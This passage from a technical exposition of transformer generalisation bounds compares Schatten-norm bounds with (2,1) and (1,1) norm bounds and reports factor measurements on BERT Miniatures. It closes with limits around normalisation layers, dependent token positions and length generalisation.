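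$$\|y_t-\hat y_t\|\le \varepsilon_V+2\,\|A_V\|\,\varepsilon_{QK}.$$

The first term is an average of errors that are each at most ε_V. In the second term, each score is off by at most ε_QK, so the weights are off by at most 2ε_QK in total, and they multiply vectors of length at most ‖A_V‖. The feedforward layer multiplies the combined error by at most ‖A_M‖ and adds its own error. Each later block then multiplies the total by at most C, so the first block's lists must be finer by a factor of about C^{L−1}. The size of a Schatten cover depends on the precision only through the power 2p/(p + 2), which is why C^L has the exponent p/(p + 2).

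The factor ln(nT) remains because the cover for the small singular values has to be accurate on every training token.

### Three constraints compared

Sakai and Imaizumi compare the bounds under three constraints, each combined with a limit on the spectral norms. They use a version of their theorem with one common exponent, which divides the permitted error better among the matrices. The table gives the factor that is divided by √n in each bound.

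| Constraint on every matrix | Schatten bound | (2,1) bound | (1,1) bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm at most F (p = 2) | √F · C^{L/2} · L · W^{3/4} | F · C^L · L^{3/2} · √W | F · C^L · L^{3/2} · W |
| Rank at most r (p = 0) | √(rLW) | C^L · L^{3/2} · √(rW) | C^L · L^{3/2} · √r · W |
| Spectral norm only (p = 0, r = W) | √L · W | C^L · L^{3/2} · W | C^L · L^{3/2} · W^{3/2} |

Under a Frobenius constraint, the Schatten bound has half the exponent of C that the (2,1) bound has, but it depends more strongly on the width. Under a rank constraint, the Schatten bound has no C^L factor and grows more slowly with depth. If only the spectral norms are constrained, it becomes the square root of the number of weights.

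In the running example (L = 10, W = 1,000, r = 10, F = √10, n = 50,000) with C = 1, the Frobenius row gives 14 for both the Schatten and the (2,1) bound, and the rank row gives 1.4 for the Schatten bound and 14 for the (2,1) bound. With C = 5, the Frobenius row rises to about 44,000 for the Schatten bound and 140 million for the (2,1) bound, while the Schatten bound in the rank row stays at 1.4.

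The table favours the new bound in two ways. First, it drops logarithms, including the logarithm of C^L, which grows in proportion to L. Restoring that logarithm multiplies the 1.4 at C = 5 by about 4. Second, the other columns assume the largest (2,1) and (1,1) norms that the constraint allows. The (2,1) bound would be much smaller for a matrix with only a few large rows.

### Measurements on BERT

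Sakai and Imaizumi evaluated the leading factors on BERT Miniatures, a public family of small versions of Google's text model BERT, and trained no models themselves. The models have depths from 2 to 12 and widths from 128 to 768. BERT has several attention heads per block and two feedforward matrices, so they adapted the formulas by treating each head separately.

They divided every curve by its value for the smallest model and compared growth rates. The Schatten factor grew more slowly than the (2,1) factor with both depth and width. The (2,1) and (1,1) norms of the trained matrices also increased with width, so treating them as constants in the older bounds is unrealistic.

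The best exponent was p = 0 for every matrix, block and head in every model. For the attention matrices this is unsurprising, since each head's products have rank at most 64 by design. The feedforward matrices have slowly decaying singular values, and a positive p would have reduced their soft count of directions, but the factors for depth and width would have grown by more. In the largest model, raising p above 0 increased every matrix's contribution, and the increase was largest in the early blocks, whose errors pass through the most later blocks.

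A calculation in the same work suggests that a positive p helps only if the singular values decay fast enough. If the i-th singular value is proportional to i^{−τ} and C^L·L = W^κ, then τ must exceed κ. For 12 blocks of width 768 and C = 5, κ is about 3.3, so the tenth singular value would have to be about 2,000 times smaller than the first.

At p = 0 the formula uses only ranks. If every matrix has the full rank its shape allows, the result depends only on the architecture, so an untrained network would get the same value. On that assumption, the value for the largest BERT model is about 82,000, and bringing the bound down to 1 would take nearly 7 billion training sequences, even without constants and logarithms. Sakai and Imaizumi expect the bounds to be vacuous at this scale, and they could not compare them with real generalisation gaps because the released models come without training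 losses. The compression certificates for fine-tuned language models are still the ones that give usable numbers.

### Normalisation layers and independent sequences

The normalisation step in these proofs shortens long vectors and leaves short ones alone, so it never increases the distance between two vectors. The layers in real transformers also lengthen short vectors. Stretching a vector of length 0.01 to length 1 magnifies an error in it about a hundredfold. The theorem covers neither this stretching nor residual connections. Fixed positional encodings are harmless, but Edelman and colleagues warn that trainable ones could make ln N grow in proportion to T.

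The spectral norms also have to be small. Muon with a weight decay of 0.1 allows them to reach 10, in which case the query-key product could reach 100 and C could reach 10 × 10 × 401 = 40,100.

In these theorems, n is the number of independent sequences, each with one label. A language model learns to predict the next token at every position, and positions in the same document depend on each other, so n is closer to the number of documents than to the number of tokens. A trillion tokens in sequences of 1,000 would give n = 1 billion. Trauger and Tewari extend their bound to predicting one masked word per sequence, which adds a factor of √K for a vocabulary of K words, or about 170 for 30,000 words.

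New data must also come from the same distribution as the training data, including the distribution of lengths. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, drop the requirement on lengths for transformers that round every number to a fixed finite set. They count parameters instead of measuring norms. Their bound contains a threshold length, and any two such transformers that agree on all strings up to that length agree on all strings.

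Near the threshold, lengthening the training strings helps far more than adding new ones. For random strings of two symbols and a threshold of 20, training on strings of up to 40 symbols instead of 20 reduces the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 590,000. The result assumes no position markers or normalisation layers, and its main version assumes that training strings are drawn uniformly at random, unlike natural text.
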